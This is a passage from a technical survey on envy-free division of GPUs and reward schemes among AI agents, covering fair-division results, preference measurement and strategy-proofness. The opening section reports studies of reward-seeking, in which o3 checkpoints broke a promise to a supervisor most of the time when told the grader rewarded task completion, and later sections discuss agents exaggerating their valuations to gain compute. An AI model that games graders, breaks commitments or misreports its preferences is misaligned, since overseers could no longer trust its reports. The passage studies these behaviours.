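A bigger problem is that an agent trained on a reward may pursue something else. Training reinforces whatever behaviour earned reward, and several goals can produce the same behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a game-playing agent that earned reward for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. Suppose a developer divides practice levels between this agent and another. The agent should want levels where the coin is easy to reach if its utility is the written reward, but levels with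 a clear path to the right if its utility is the goal it learned. A test for envy could therefore give opposite answers depending on which definition of utility it uses.

A language model can also learn to pursue the grader's approval, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that shares the developer's aims. To tell them apart, the team trained two copies of a model on synthetic documents that gave them different beliefs about the grader. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise.

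The models were checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% if they said it rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. In a separate test of coding style, the models also sided more with the grader, on average, as training went on.

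A reward-seeking agent pursues what it believes will be rewarded, which may differ from the written reward, so reward-seeking doesn't necessarily make the written reward a better measure of utility. The two late copies had the same history of reward and still made opposite choices. Højmark and colleagues also warn that a model may attend to graders in coding tasks and ignore them in conversation, so one valuation may not fit everything in an agent's bundle.

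### The preferences that explain its behaviour

Anyone who can run an agent can observe its behaviour and look for a reward function that would explain it, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. However, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. If an agent always picks an hour on the fast GPU over an hour on the slow one, its speedup must be above 1, but it could be 2 or 5. Suppose this agent has the slow GPU and a quarter of the fast one, and another agent has the rest of the fast one. The first agent envies the second if its speedup is 5, but not if it is 2.

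Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data. Let $R(s,a,s')$ be the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in state $s'$, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor. One change that never affects the best behaviour is potential shaping, which assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to every state and replaces the reward with

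$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for the first:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Shaping therefore changes the total by an amount that depends only on the starting state. If every bundle starts the agent in the same state, this amount is the same for all of them and doesn't affect the agent's envy. But if one bundle includes a better starting point, such as a more advanced checkpoint, shaping can create or remove envy.

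Another ambiguity is harder to avoid, because better hardware often changes an agent's chances of success. Suppose an agent's experiments succeed half the time with its own bundle. Its reward averages 0.5 whether it gets 1 for success and 0 for failure or the reverse, and we can't tell which from its behaviour. With another agent's bundle, the experiments would succeed 90% of the time, so the average would be 0.9 if success is rewarded and 0.1 if failure is. The agent therefore envies the other agent only if success is rewarded.

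Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond odd explanations such as a reward for failure. If a new environment changes the probabilities of an action's outcomes, a reward function that perfectly fits the old behaviour can have any average value in the new environment. This result applies only if rewards can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action. Watching the agent in several environments also narrows the set of possible reward functions.

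| Change to the reward function | Effect on the value of bundles | Are envy comparisons safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply every reward by the same positive number | multiplies every value by that number | yes |
| Potential shaping, same starting state for every bundle | shifts every value by the same amount | yes |
| Potential shaping, different starting states | can shift each value by a different amount | no |
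| Square every reward | can change which total is larger | no |
| Move reward between an action's outcomes, keeping the average under the agent's own bundle | can change the value of other bundles | no |

Squaring the value of a whole bundle leaves envy unchanged, but squaring the reward for each hour would raise agent 1's speedup from 2 to 4 in the running example.

Choices between gambles reveal much more. Suppose a developer offers an agent either an hour on the slow GPU or a chance $p$ of an hour on the fast one. If agent 1 is indifferent at $p=1/2$ and agent 2 at $p=1/5$, their speedups are 2 and 5. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for agents that maximise expected total reward, such choices determine the reward of everything the agent can reach, except for changes of scale and shaping that shifts every total by the same amount. Neither affects envy, although a shift can change whether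 a split is proportional. If an agent makes more mistakes when options are close in value, its error rate also shows how close they are.

Real choices also depend on beliefs and limited planning. An agent may cooperate because it cares about its partner, expects something in return or has misjudged what the partner will do. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates preferences together with decision-making habits such as short-sightedness, repeating the last action and random lapses. Language models given 24 personas with different priorities played three games that pit private gain against shared benefits. Preferences inferred from 15 standard tests did not consistently predict how the models played, but a description fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others. A developer would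 therefore do better to observe agents in conditions close to the training run than to rely on a general test.

### What the agent says it prefers

Anyone with access to a language model can ask what it prefers. The answers may be deliberate misreports, and even honest ones are useful only if they are consistent. Suppose an agent prefers bundle B to A, C to B, and A to C. Whichever of the three it receives, it will envy the agent that has the bundle it prefers to its own.

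Such cycles are rare in capable models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, and a utility function fitted to each model predicted most of its choices. The functions predicted open-ended answers less well. When the models answered questions in their own words, the largest named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

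The main challenge to these results is that preferences change with context. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, asking some questions on their own and others within a task, such as writing a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay. The broad ranking of different kinds of outcome held up, but exchange rates between outcomes, such as lives in one region against lives in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. Nobody has shown that rates between types of hardware shift as much. If they did, agent 1's stated speedup could rise from 2 to 4.94, almost the same as agent 2's.

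*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between sooner and later rewards and found that several model families often changed their answer when the two options swapped places. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explores whether one model's repeated choices combine several rankings. If they do, an agent could envy another under one ranking but not under a different one.

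In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made choices more consequential by requiring 20 models to carry out the tasks they picked. More capable models had stronger preferences with fewer cycles, so the newest models may be more consistent than those in any of these studies. The models picked the shorter version of a task more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. If agents in training have similar preferences, their share of chores such as grading may matter to them as well as their share of compute.

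A consistent ranking of outcomes can show which bundle a model would choose without showing that the model would work any harder to get it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ranked outcomes for seven models, and the rankings predicted 94.4% of choices not used to fit them. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if they won. Blind judges preferred work done for a high-ranked outcome over work done for a low-ranked one in 51.2% of decided comparisons, close to chance. Work done after a direct appeal for more effort won 76.8% of the time.

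### Envy and the dislike of being behind

In fair division, an agent envies another if it values the other's bundle more than its own, so checking for envy takes only that agent's valuation. An agent can also dislike being behind, with or without envy, but this depends on how its results compare with another agent's, so both must be measured in a common unit.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, deliberately gave agents such a dislike, using a formula that economists had developed for people. If agent $i$ earns $r_i$ and there are $N$ agents, its utility is

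$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(r_j-r_i,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max(r_i-r_j,0).$$

The first penalty is for being behind and the second is for being ahead. Rewards in the games arrived at different times, so the team applied the penalties to running totals that gave older rewards less weight. The best results came from $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=0.05$.

Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents that could fine each other in early versions of Harvest and Cleanup, the apple-collecting games that Xu and colleagues later used for α-fairness. In Harvest, the group did much better even if only one agent disliked being behind, because that agent could fine others for taking too many apples. In Cleanup, disliking being ahead helped, but disliking being behind did not.

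The formula turns an agent that is behind into a rival. With two agents, if agent 1 is behind, its utility becomes

$$U_1 = r_1-\alpha(r_2-r_1) = (1+\alpha)\left(r_1-\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,r_2\right).$$

Apart from scale, this is the rivalry payoff from the running example, which is an agent's own speed minus $k$ times the other's, with $k=5/6$ when $\alpha=5$. Agent 2 is ahead, so the small penalty $\beta$ gives it a $k$ of about −0.05, meaning it benefits slightly from agent 1's speed. Agent 1 has the slow GPU, and for an envy-free split it now needs 35% to 40% of the fast one, compared with 25% to 40% before.

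Under the identical split, agent 1 trains at 1.5 and agent 2 at 3, so agent 1 loses 7.5 for being behind, even though the split is still envy-free. The penalty also depends on the unit used to measure training, since the equal-budget market's split leaves agent 1 behind in hours of slow-GPU training but not in hours of fast-GPU training.

Some language models make choices that look like a dislike of being behind, even though nobody gave them such a formula. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, had eight models divide points between themselves and another model. Each conversation had three turns. The model chose an option, learned whether it was ahead or behind and could switch, then saw an assumed choice by its peer and could switch again. With 56 pairings and 16 scenarios, there were 896 conversations for each of three sets of options. The first set was:

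| Option | Model's points | Peer's points | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| D | −3 | −5 | 2 |

A model that valued only its own points would choose A. It would envy its peer in the fair-division sense, because the peer would get 7 points and it would get 5, but it would not give up a point to change that. Under Hughes and colleagues' formula, a model prefers B if $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$ by more than 0.5.

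Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B on every turn. Mistral Small 3.2 also reliably chose B, but Ramamoorthy and colleagues call its choices cooperative and say the other two models were maximising their relative advantage. The choices alone do not support that distinction. Llama 4 Maverick was the most willing to give up its own points to reduce its peer's. In one conversation, a Qwen model switched from A to C after an aggressive move by its peer, and lost four points. A dislike of being behind does not explain this, because B would have given it the same lead and three more points.

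The models also filled in questionnaires about how they would feel if another model outperformed them. Average ratings ranged from 4.73 to 6.73 on a seven-point scale of intensity. Ramamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge that these answers are weak evidence of any feeling, because a model may simply give the answer that the scenario seems to call for. The point game has a similar weakness, since its prompts told the models that they were competing.

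### Reasons to care about envy, and the case for total performance

The case for avoiding envy is clearest when agents belong to different people, such as teams that share a cluster. Those people have a claim to fair treatment, so the division should use their valuations, which an agent may estimate poorly. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested language models' estimates of what a person would pay for different items. If the estimates were consistent, the difference between two items' prices would equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping them, but no single utility function could faithfully reproduce the models' answers. Asking the people themselves or measuring how fast their agents train would be safer.

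Envy might also affect how agents behave, and for this purpose an agent's utility is whatever it actually pursues. An agent that envies another has a reason to misreport its valuation if that would get it the other's share. It may also gain by obstructing the other agent until the developer agrees to a swap, so removing envy could make cooperation more stable. There is little evidence that envy-free splits have this effect. Hughes and colleagues improved cooperation by changing the agents' rewards in games with fines, and did not test whether envy-free shares would help. Zhou and Ackerman's result also gives some reason to doubt that a language model would work less hard because it ranked another agent's share above its own.

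Another reason is that AI agents might have moral status, meaning that their interests would matter for their own sake. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues note that models' preferences may support claims about AI welfare, but they take no position on whether models have experiences or moral status. If agents did have interests, a developer would need to know which bundles were good for them, and their rewards and choices might not show that. An envy-free division could still harm them, since two agents with equally harmful shares would not envy each other.

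A developer could object that only total performance matters. If one developer owns all the agents and the agents have no interests of their own, giving one of them less compute wrongs nobody. Requiring an envy-free split cannot raise the best achievable total and may lower it. In the running example, the highest total training speed is 6, with agent 2 using the whole fast GPU. The best envy-free split reaches 5.25, which is 12.5% less.

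Aiming at the total can backfire if it means training every agent on the group's reward. Hughes and colleagues point out that this works badly because some agents become lazy and leave the work to others. But a developer can reward each agent separately and still send compute wherever it adds most to the total.

The reply is therefore convincing when all the agents have one owner, unless envy makes the agents behave worse. It is much weaker when they have different owners, because a higher total does not compensate the owner whose agent received less.

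## Guarantees that need no knowledge of the agents' utilities

A developer who cannot measure an agent's utility, or cannot decide what it is, can still make some guarantees about envy. A few hold for every valuation the agent might have. Others require only a ranking, a rough range or the agent's own choice.

### Why ignorance leaves only the identical split

Suppose the pool contains several types of divisible hardware, and the developer knows only that the agents' valuations are additive. The identical split is then the only split of the whole pool that is certain to be envy-free. Let $x_{ig}$ be the amount of type $g$ that agent $i$ gets, and let $w_{ig} \ge 0$ be the value of one unit to that agent, so that

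$$v_i(x_i) = \sum_g w_{ig}\,x_{ig}.$$

If $x_{ig} < x_{jg}$ for some type $g$, agent $i$ may value only that type and would then envy agent $j$. A safe split must therefore give all $n$ agents the same amount of each type, which is $1/n$ of the total.

Knowing that every agent has some use for every type doesn't help, because agent $i$ may value type $g$ at 1 and each of the others at almost nothing. Then no amount of the others makes up for having less of $g$.

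Aleksandrov and Walsh (2020) proved a closely related result in *Strategy-proofness, Envy-freeness and Pareto efficiency in Online Fair Division with Additive Utilities*. In their setting, whole items arrive one at a time, and a rule must assign each before the next appears. The rule can use each agent's value for the current item but has no information about later items. If every agent places some value on every item, the only rules that avoid envy in expectation are those that give all agents an equal chance of each item.

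The proof goes item by item. If the agents have had equal chances so far, each expects the same value from every agent's bundle. An agent with a smaller chance of getting the next item would then envy an agent with a larger chance, and a later item might not arrive to compensate it. Not knowing the future therefore has much the same effect as not knowing the agents' valuations.

Giving each agent an equal chance at every item requires no knowledge of their utilities, but it can leave every agent with less than it could have had. Suppose one agent values two items at 1 and 2, and the other values them at 2 and 1. Equal chances give each agent an expected value of 1.5, but each could have had the item it prefers, worth 2.

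### What a ranking adds

The developer may at least know how each agent ranks the types of GPU. *Cake Cutting Algorithms for Piecewise Constant and Piecewise Uniform Valuations* (Aziz and Ye, 2013) calls a division of a cake robustly envy-free if it stays envy-free for every valuation that ranks the parts of the cake in the same order. A division of GPUs meets this standard exactly when, for every $k$, each agent has at least as much of its $k$ favourite types in total as any other agent has of those types. This is enough because any valuation with that ranking is a sum of bonuses, one for being the favourite type, one for being among the top two, and so on.

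If two agents have the same ranking, the condition applies in both directions, so their bundles must be identical. In the running example, knowing that both agents train faster on the fast GPU therefore allows no new split.

Knowing how agents rank the resource types helps when their rankings differ. Aziz and Ye's algorithm builds on a method in which all agents "eat" their favourite remaining type at the same speed until nothing is left. Because each agent is always eating the best type still available to it, it gets at least as much of its own top $k$ types as any other agent does, for every $k$. Suppose DCGAN, the image generator that ran slightly faster on a P40 than on a P100, shares one V100, one P100 and one P40 with a model that prefers the P100 to the P40. Each gets half of the V100, their shared first choice, and then all of its second choice. Neither can envy the other, whatever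 the size of the differences in speed.

Aziz and Ye also prove that no algorithm using rankings alone can both guarantee every agent $1/n$ of the cake's value and always be Pareto efficient. A developer who wants both therefore needs some information about how strongly the agents prefer some pieces to others.

### What a rough range adds

It can be enough to know a speedup approximately. In the running example, suppose agent 1 gets the slow GPU and 0.3 of the fast one, and agent 2 gets the other 0.7. If their speedups are $k_1$ and $k_2$, neither envies the other when

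$$1 + 0.3k_1 \ge 0.7k_1 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.7k_2 \ge 1 + 0.3k_2,$$

which means that $k_1$ is at most 2.5 and $k_2$ is at least 2.5. The developer needs no other information. At the true speedups of 2 and 5, the agents train at 1.6 and 3.5, for a total of 5.1. The identical split gives 4.5 and the best envy-free split gives 5.25, so this rough knowledge secures 80% of the possible gain.

If agent 1 gets the slow GPU and a fraction $(t-1)/(2t)$ of the fast one, the split is envy-free for any $t$ between the two speedups ($k_1 \le t \le k_2$).

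In general, let $W_i$ be the set of valuations that agent $i$ might have, each written as a list $w$ of values per unit. If $W_i$ is a region with flat sides, such as a range for each type of hardware, the developer can look for a split that satisfies

$$\begin{aligned}
w\cdot(x_i - x_j) &\ge 0 && \text{for all agents } i, j \text{ and every corner } w \text{ of } W_i,\\
\textstyle\sum_i x_{ig} &= R_g && \text{for every type } g,\\
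x_{ig} &\ge 0,
\end{aligned}$$

where $R_g$ is the amount of type $g$ in the pool. Checking the corners is enough, because every other valuation in $W_i$ is an average of corners. All the constraints are linear, so standard software can find the split with the highest total speed at the developer's best estimates. The identical split always satisfies them, so a solution always exists.

With two types of GPU, knowing the ranges of two agents' speedups is useful only if the ranges don't overlap. If both ranges include all speedups from 3 to 4, the agents could share any speedup in that interval. To rule out envy, they would have to value the two bundles equally at every one of those speedups, which is possible only if the bundles are identical.

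The same reasoning applies to each pair in a larger group. Gavel's three jobs, for example, have speedups of 4, 3 and 2 on the fast GPU. If the developer knows each speedup only to within 20%, the ranges are 3.2 to 4.8, 2.4 to 3.6, and 1.6 to 2.4. The first two ranges overlap, so those jobs must get identical bundles. The best safe split gives each of them about 47% of the fast GPU and gives the third job the remaining 6% and the slow GPU. The total speed is 4.42, compared with 4 under the identical split and 4.5 in an equal-budget market that uses the exact speedups.

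Measured speedups may often be this precise, but stated preferences may not be. If the errors were as large as Trhlik and colleagues' median, a factor of 2.47 in either direction, the ranges around speedups of 2 and 5 would overlap, and only the identical split would be safe.

Planning for the average valuation instead of the whole range gives a much weaker guarantee. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) gives the example of one person getting $100 and another getting a lottery ticket worth $100 on average. Neither envies the other if the ticket is valued at its average, but one of them always envies the other once the ticket is drawn. If each gets $50 and one of them also gets the ticket, the division is unequal on average but causes no envy 99% of the time. An accelerator that will probably be useless but might be extremely fast would create the same problem.

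### Letting the agents choose

A developer can also let all agents choose freely from the same menu of bundles. If each picks the bundle it values most, no agent envies another, because it could have picked the other's bundle. The developer doesn't need to know anything about the agents' valuations, which need not be additive. An equal-budget market offers the same guarantee, since every agent chooses from the bundles that the same budget can buy at the same prices.

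Menus work especially well for training signals because they can't run out. A developer could offer several reward schemes and let each agent choose one. Gan and colleagues point out that their envy-free schemes correspond exactly to mechanisms that lead an agent to reveal its true reward function. Their scheme with identical penalties is in effect a menu with one entry. To set the penalty, a teacher needs to know only a limit on the agents' own rewards and the highest discount factor in the group.

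Hardware does run out. Suppose the developer sets a price of 2.5 slow hours for each fast hour and gives each agent a budget of 1.75 slow hours, enough to buy half the pool. An agent whose speedup is above 2.5 will spend its whole budget on 0.7 hours of the fast GPU. If both agents try to do so and the developer serves them in order, only 0.3 fast hours are left for the second. The second agent envies the first even if it also gets the whole slow GPU.

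With additive valuations, the developer can avoid this by cutting all orders by the same proportion and sharing whatever is left equally. Neither step changes which bundle an agent prefers. With the true speedups of 2 and 5, the procedure works as follows:

1. Agent 1 orders 1.75 hours on the slow GPU, and agent 2 orders 0.7 hours on the fast one.
2. The slow GPU has only one hour available, so the developer cuts both orders to 4/7 of their size. Agent 1 gets the whole slow GPU and agent 2 gets 0.4 of the fast one.
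3. The other 0.6 of the fast GPU remains, and each agent gets half of it.

Agent 1 ends up with the slow GPU and 0.3 of the fast one, the split from the range example, although the developer never learned either speedup. If both speedups were above 2.5, both agents would order fast hours and receive the identical split. The procedure is always envy-free if the agents order well, but a badly chosen price reduces the gain. An equal-budget market avoids the cuts by adjusting prices until the orders fit the supply.

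The guarantee also fails if an agent chooses badly. Suppose agent 1's speedup is 3, but it estimates it at 2 and orders slow hours. It then trains at a rate of 1.9, but would train at 2.1 with agent 2's share. Models in training face this risk because they may not know how fast they would learn on hardware they have never used.

*Robust Market Equilibria with Uncertain Preferences* (Murray, Kroer and colleagues, 2019) bounds the envy that uncertain valuations can cause in an equal-budget market. Each buyer has a set of possible valuations and buys the bundle with the highest worst-case value over that set. A buyer can still envy another once its true valuation is known, because the valuation that is worst for one bundle may not be the worst for another. With one unit of each good, this envy is at most $2w$, where $w$ is the largest difference between any two valuations in the set, summed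 over all the goods.

For an agent whose speedup is between 2 and 3, $w$ is 1 and the limit is 2, which is half the most the pool in the running example could be worth to it. The limit is more useful when the estimates are more precise. Murray and colleagues also simulated markets in which 200 people with equal budgets bought shares of 50 or 500 films, using valuations estimated from real ratings. Planning for the worst case reduced the worst-case envy. In every experiment, it did less harm under the estimated valuations than ignoring the uncertainty did in the worst case.

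### One agent with an unknown valuation

Cut-and-choose requires only the cutter's valuation. In the running example, a developer who has measured only agent 1 can make two bundles that agent 1 values equally, one with the slow GPU and a quarter of the fast one, and the other with the remaining three quarters of the fast one. Agent 2 then picks the second bundle, and the total speed is 5.25, the highest of any envy-free split. If the developer had measured only agent 2 instead, the bundles would be 0.6 of the fast GPU and everything else, and the total would be only 4.8.

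*Fair Division with a Secretive Agent* (Arunachaleswaran, Barman and Rathi, 2018) extends this idea to any number of agents. The developer uses the valuations of $n-1$ agents to make $n$ bundles, and the remaining agent, whose valuation is unknown, picks first. The other agents must be content whichever bundle it takes. With three agents, this works if agent 1 would accept bundle A or B and agent 2 would accept B or C. If the unknown agent takes A, agent 1 gets B and agent 2 gets C. If it takes B, they get A and C, and if it takes C, they get A and B.

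Whole items can always be split into bundles so that, whichever bundle the unknown agent takes, the rest can be assigned to the known agents with EF1. This requires that an extra item never makes a bundle worse for a known agent, but the unknown agent can have any valuation. For a cake, the method of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues makes the known agents' envy as small as the developer likes, though the agents may get many separate intervals. The number of queries grows polynomially as the allowed envy shrinks. There is also a division that gives each agent a single block and leaves no envy whichever block the unknown agent takes. *Envy-free cake division without assuming the players prefer nonempty pieces* (2018) credits this theorem to Woodall. However, Stromquist's result means that no protocol can always find such a division for three or more agents.

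This could work for a laboratory that adds one new or externally owned agent to a group whose utilities it has already measured. It does not work for two such agents, because both may want the same bundle. *How to share a cake with a secret agent* (2018) notes the same limit for its own method, which guarantees each agent $1/n$ of the value.

### Truthful agents among liars

An agent that answers an envy-free cake-cutting protocol's queries truthfully will not envy any other agent, even if all the others lie. The protocol uses only the answers. If a liar's answers are consistent with each other, some valuation would have produced them, so the protocol runs as it would if the liar really had that valuation. Because the protocol guarantees envy-freeness for every combination of valuations, the division is envy-free under the reported valuations. The truthful agent reported its real valuation,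 and whether it envies anyone does not depend on the other agents' valuations.

Answers can also contradict each other, for example if an agent values one hour more highly than a day that includes it. The developer can reject any answer that conflicts with earlier ones. Liars cannot make the protocol run indefinitely, because Aziz's limit on the number of queries holds for every valid answer to a cut query, even when an agent could truthfully give several.

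The same argument applies to any rule that is always envy-free according to the reported valuations, such as an equal-budget market that a developer computes from the agents' reports. It does not apply to an honest agent that misjudges its own valuation.

Another agent's lie can still reduce what a truthful agent gets. In the earlier example of a GPU shared for 24 hours, agent 1 gets 67% of the value if agent 2 cuts truthfully at hour 8. Suppose agent 2 knows that agent 1 values all hours equally and cuts just before hour 12 instead. Agent 1 still takes the later part and has no envy, but its share falls to just over 50%. Aziz and Ye note that in much of the cake-cutting literature, "strategy-proof" means that telling the truth gives an agent the best worst-case outcome. This is much weaker than the usual requirement that an agent can never gain by lying.

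### Whole items with rankings alone

When items can't be divided, knowing how agents rank them may not be enough to tell whether a split causes envy. Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues (2013), in *Fair Assignment of Indivisible Objects under Ordinal Preferences*, distinguish two guarantees for agents with additive valuations. A split is necessarily envy-free if no agent envies another under any valuations that fit the rankings, and possibly envy-free if each agent has at least one such valuation under which it envies nobody.

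In one example, two agents divide four items. Agent 1 ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4 from best to worst, and agent 2 ranks them 2, 3, 1, 4. If agent 1 gets items 1 and 4, and agent 2 gets items 2 and 3, the split is possibly envy-free. Agent 2 has its two favourites, so it cannot envy agent 1. If agent 1 values items 1 to 4 at 9, 4, 3 and 1, its bundle is worth 10 to it and the other is worth 7, so it has no envy. But if it values them at 5, 4, 3 and 1, the bundles are worth 6 and 7, and it envies agent 2.

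The test for necessary envy-freeness is the same as for types of GPU. For every $k$, each agent must have at least as many of its own top $k$ items as any other agent has. No split of these four items passes, because both agents have items 1, 2 and 3 as their top three, and three items cannot be divided equally between two agents. If agent 2 ranked the items 2, 3, 4, 1 instead, giving items 1 and 3 to agent 1 and items 2 and 4 to agent 2 would be necessarily envy-free.

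The test also requires every agent to get the same number of items, so the total must be a multiple of $n$. If all the rankings are strict, no two agents can have the same favourite, so most groups that compete for one fastest machine fail the test. Deciding whether a necessarily envy-free split exists is NP-complete in general but quick for two agents. Checking a given split is easy, and *Verification of Stochastic Dominance Envy-Freeness in Time Proportional to Input Size* (2026) reduces the time to a minimum.

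A split that is envy-free on rankings alone is more likely to exist when there are many items and the agents' preferences vary. In *On the Existence of Envy-Free Allocations Beyond Additive Valuations*, Benadè and Halpern (2023) prove that if each agent's preferences are random, such a split very probably exists once the number of items is a multiple of $n$ and much larger than $n^2$. For ten agents, that means many more than 100 items. Evaluation slots that test different skills might come close to these conditions, but machines that every agent ranks in the same order do not.

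EF1 is much easier to guarantee. Round-robin picking achieves it for additive valuations using only each agent's ranking of the items. If an agent always picks its favourite remaining item, any envy it has of another agent disappears when one item is removed from that agent's bundle. This holds whatever the others pick, because the proof compares the agent's picks only with items that were still available when it chose.

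Errors in the ranking weaken this guarantee. Dang, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Division Under Inaccurate Preferences*, study $m$ items worth between 0 and $b$ each, when every estimate of an item's value may be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$. If the agents take turns according to the estimates, no agent values another's bundle at more than

$$2\varepsilon\left\lceil \frac{m}{n}\right\rceil + b$$

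above its own. The $b$ is the one item that EF1 allows, and the rest is the largest error that can build up over the two bundles. With 200 slots, 20 agents, values of up to 1 and errors of up to 0.1, envy can reach 3, whereas a correct ranking would limit it to 1.

Dang and colleagues show that no deterministic rule can do much better, since none can guarantee envy below $2\varepsilon m/n$, which is 2 in the example. If all the estimates are equal, an agent may value each item in its own bundle at $\varepsilon$ less than estimated and each item in another agent's bundle at $\varepsilon$ more. An error that raises or lowers all of one agent's estimates equally is harmless, because the agents get almost the same number of items. The developer can therefore estimate the values from repeated choices between pairs of items, which show how much more an agent values one item than another but not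 how much it values either.

### An equal lottery before the draw

If each agent has an equal chance of getting each item, no agent envies another before the draw, because all agents face the same probabilities for every possible bundle. This holds for any valuation, additive or not. For whole items, the equal lottery is the counterpart of the identical split.

The guarantee holds only until the draw, but with many items, good and bad luck partly cancel out. *Online Fair Division* (2019), a survey, reports that if items arrive one at a time and each goes to a random agent, the largest envy divided by the number of items shrinks towards zero. No rule that must assign items on arrival can do better than this random rule by more than logarithmic factors. If two agents toss a coin for each identical slot, the typical gap between them is about 10 slots out of 100, but only about 100 out of 10,000.

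In the table, the total speeds come from the running example, where the best envy-free split reaches 5.25.

| Guarantee | Information needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No envy, from the identical split | none | no gain from differences between agents (total speed 4.5) |
| No envy, from rankings of hardware types | each agent's ranking | identical bundles for agents that rank the types alike |
| No envy for every valuation in a range | a range for each agent | some lost speed (total 5.1), or identical bundles where ranges of speedups overlap |
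| No envy, from a common menu or common prices with equal budgets | none for the developer, but each agent must know its own valuation | spare supply, adjusted prices or smaller orders |
| No envy, from identical penalties on reward | a limit on the agents' own rewards and the highest discount factor | large penalties for any agent that is still exploring |
| No envy for one unknown agent, which chooses first | the valuations of all the others | only EF1 or slight envy for the others, if there are three or more agents |
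| No envy for a truthful agent in a cake-cutting protocol | exact answers to the protocol's queries (on the order of $n^3$ with Ye's protocol) | many measurements and scattered intervals |
| Necessary envy-freeness for whole items | each agent's ranking | often impossible, especially if agents share a favourite |
| EF1, from taking turns | each agent's ranking | envy of up to one item, or more if the rankings are wrong |
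| No envy before the draw, from an equal lottery | none | envy after the draw, and items that go to agents with little use for them |

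## When agents can misreport what they value

Under an envy-free rule, an agent that lies cannot make a truthful agent envious, but it can leave that agent with less compute and slow the whole group down. A rule is strategy-proof if no agent can gain by misreporting its valuation. Giving every agent an identical share is envy-free, and it is strategy-proof because it ignores reports. Misreporting becomes a problem when a developer uses reports to improve on the identical split.

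Most of the research is about people or companies that share resources. It applies to AI agents if their owners report what the agents value, or if the developer asks the agents themselves.

### Exaggerated speedups

OEF, the scheduler that Mo and colleagues built for shared GPU clusters, has two versions. Let $w_{ig}$ be agent $i$'s speed on GPU type $g$ relative to the slowest type, $x_{ig}$ the amount it gets, and $R_g$ the supply. The no-envy version solves a linear program for the highest total speed:

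$$\begin{aligned}
\max_x\ & \sum_i \sum_g w_{ig}x_{ig}\\
\text{subject to}\ & \sum_i x_{ig} \le R_g && \text{for every type } g,\\
& \sum_g w_{ig}x_{ig} \ge \sum_g w_{ig}x_{jg} && \text{for all agents } i, j.
\end{aligned}$$

The equal-speed version has the same objective and supply limits, but it replaces the last condition with

$$\sum_g w_{ig}x_{ig} = \sum_g w_{jg}x_{jg} \quad \text{for all agents } i, j.$$

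In the running example, the no-envy version gives agent 1 the slow GPU and a quarter of the fast one. If agent 1 claims a speedup of $k$ instead of 2, and $k$ is below agent 2's 5, its share of the fast GPU becomes $(k-1)/(2k)$. By claiming 4, it gets 37.5% and trains at 1.75 instead of 1.5. Agent 2's speed falls from 3.75 to 3.125, and the total falls from 5.25 to 4.875. The lie would change the allocation in an equal-budget market in the same way.

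Agent 2 has nothing to gain from a false report as long as agent 1 claims less than 5. This contradicts Mo and colleagues, who say that agent 2 would respond to agent 1's lie by lying too, until both agents ended up with the identical split. Agent 1's best claim is just under 5, which raises its speed to almost 1.8 and lowers the total to about 4.8, still more than the identical split's 4.5. Neither agent envies the other at any point.

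The paper proves that no rule can be envy-free and strategy-proof and also reach the highest total speed that envy-freeness allows. To reach that total, the rule must give the agent with the lowest speedup as little as possible without making it envy another agent. That agent is then indifferent between its own bundle and another's. If it slightly exaggerates its speedup, it appears to envy the other bundle, and the rule has to give it more of the faster hardware. Mo and colleagues prove the same result with the sharing incentive in place of envy-freeness.

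Users can also gain by exaggerating under the two older schedulers. When three users have speedups of 2, 3 and 4, the first can raise its speed from 1.18 to 1.22 under Gandiva_fair by claiming a speedup of 2.8, because the false claim gets it more in exchange for its fast GPU time. Under Gavel, claiming 2.5 raises the same user's speed from 1.09 to 1.15.

### Understated speedups

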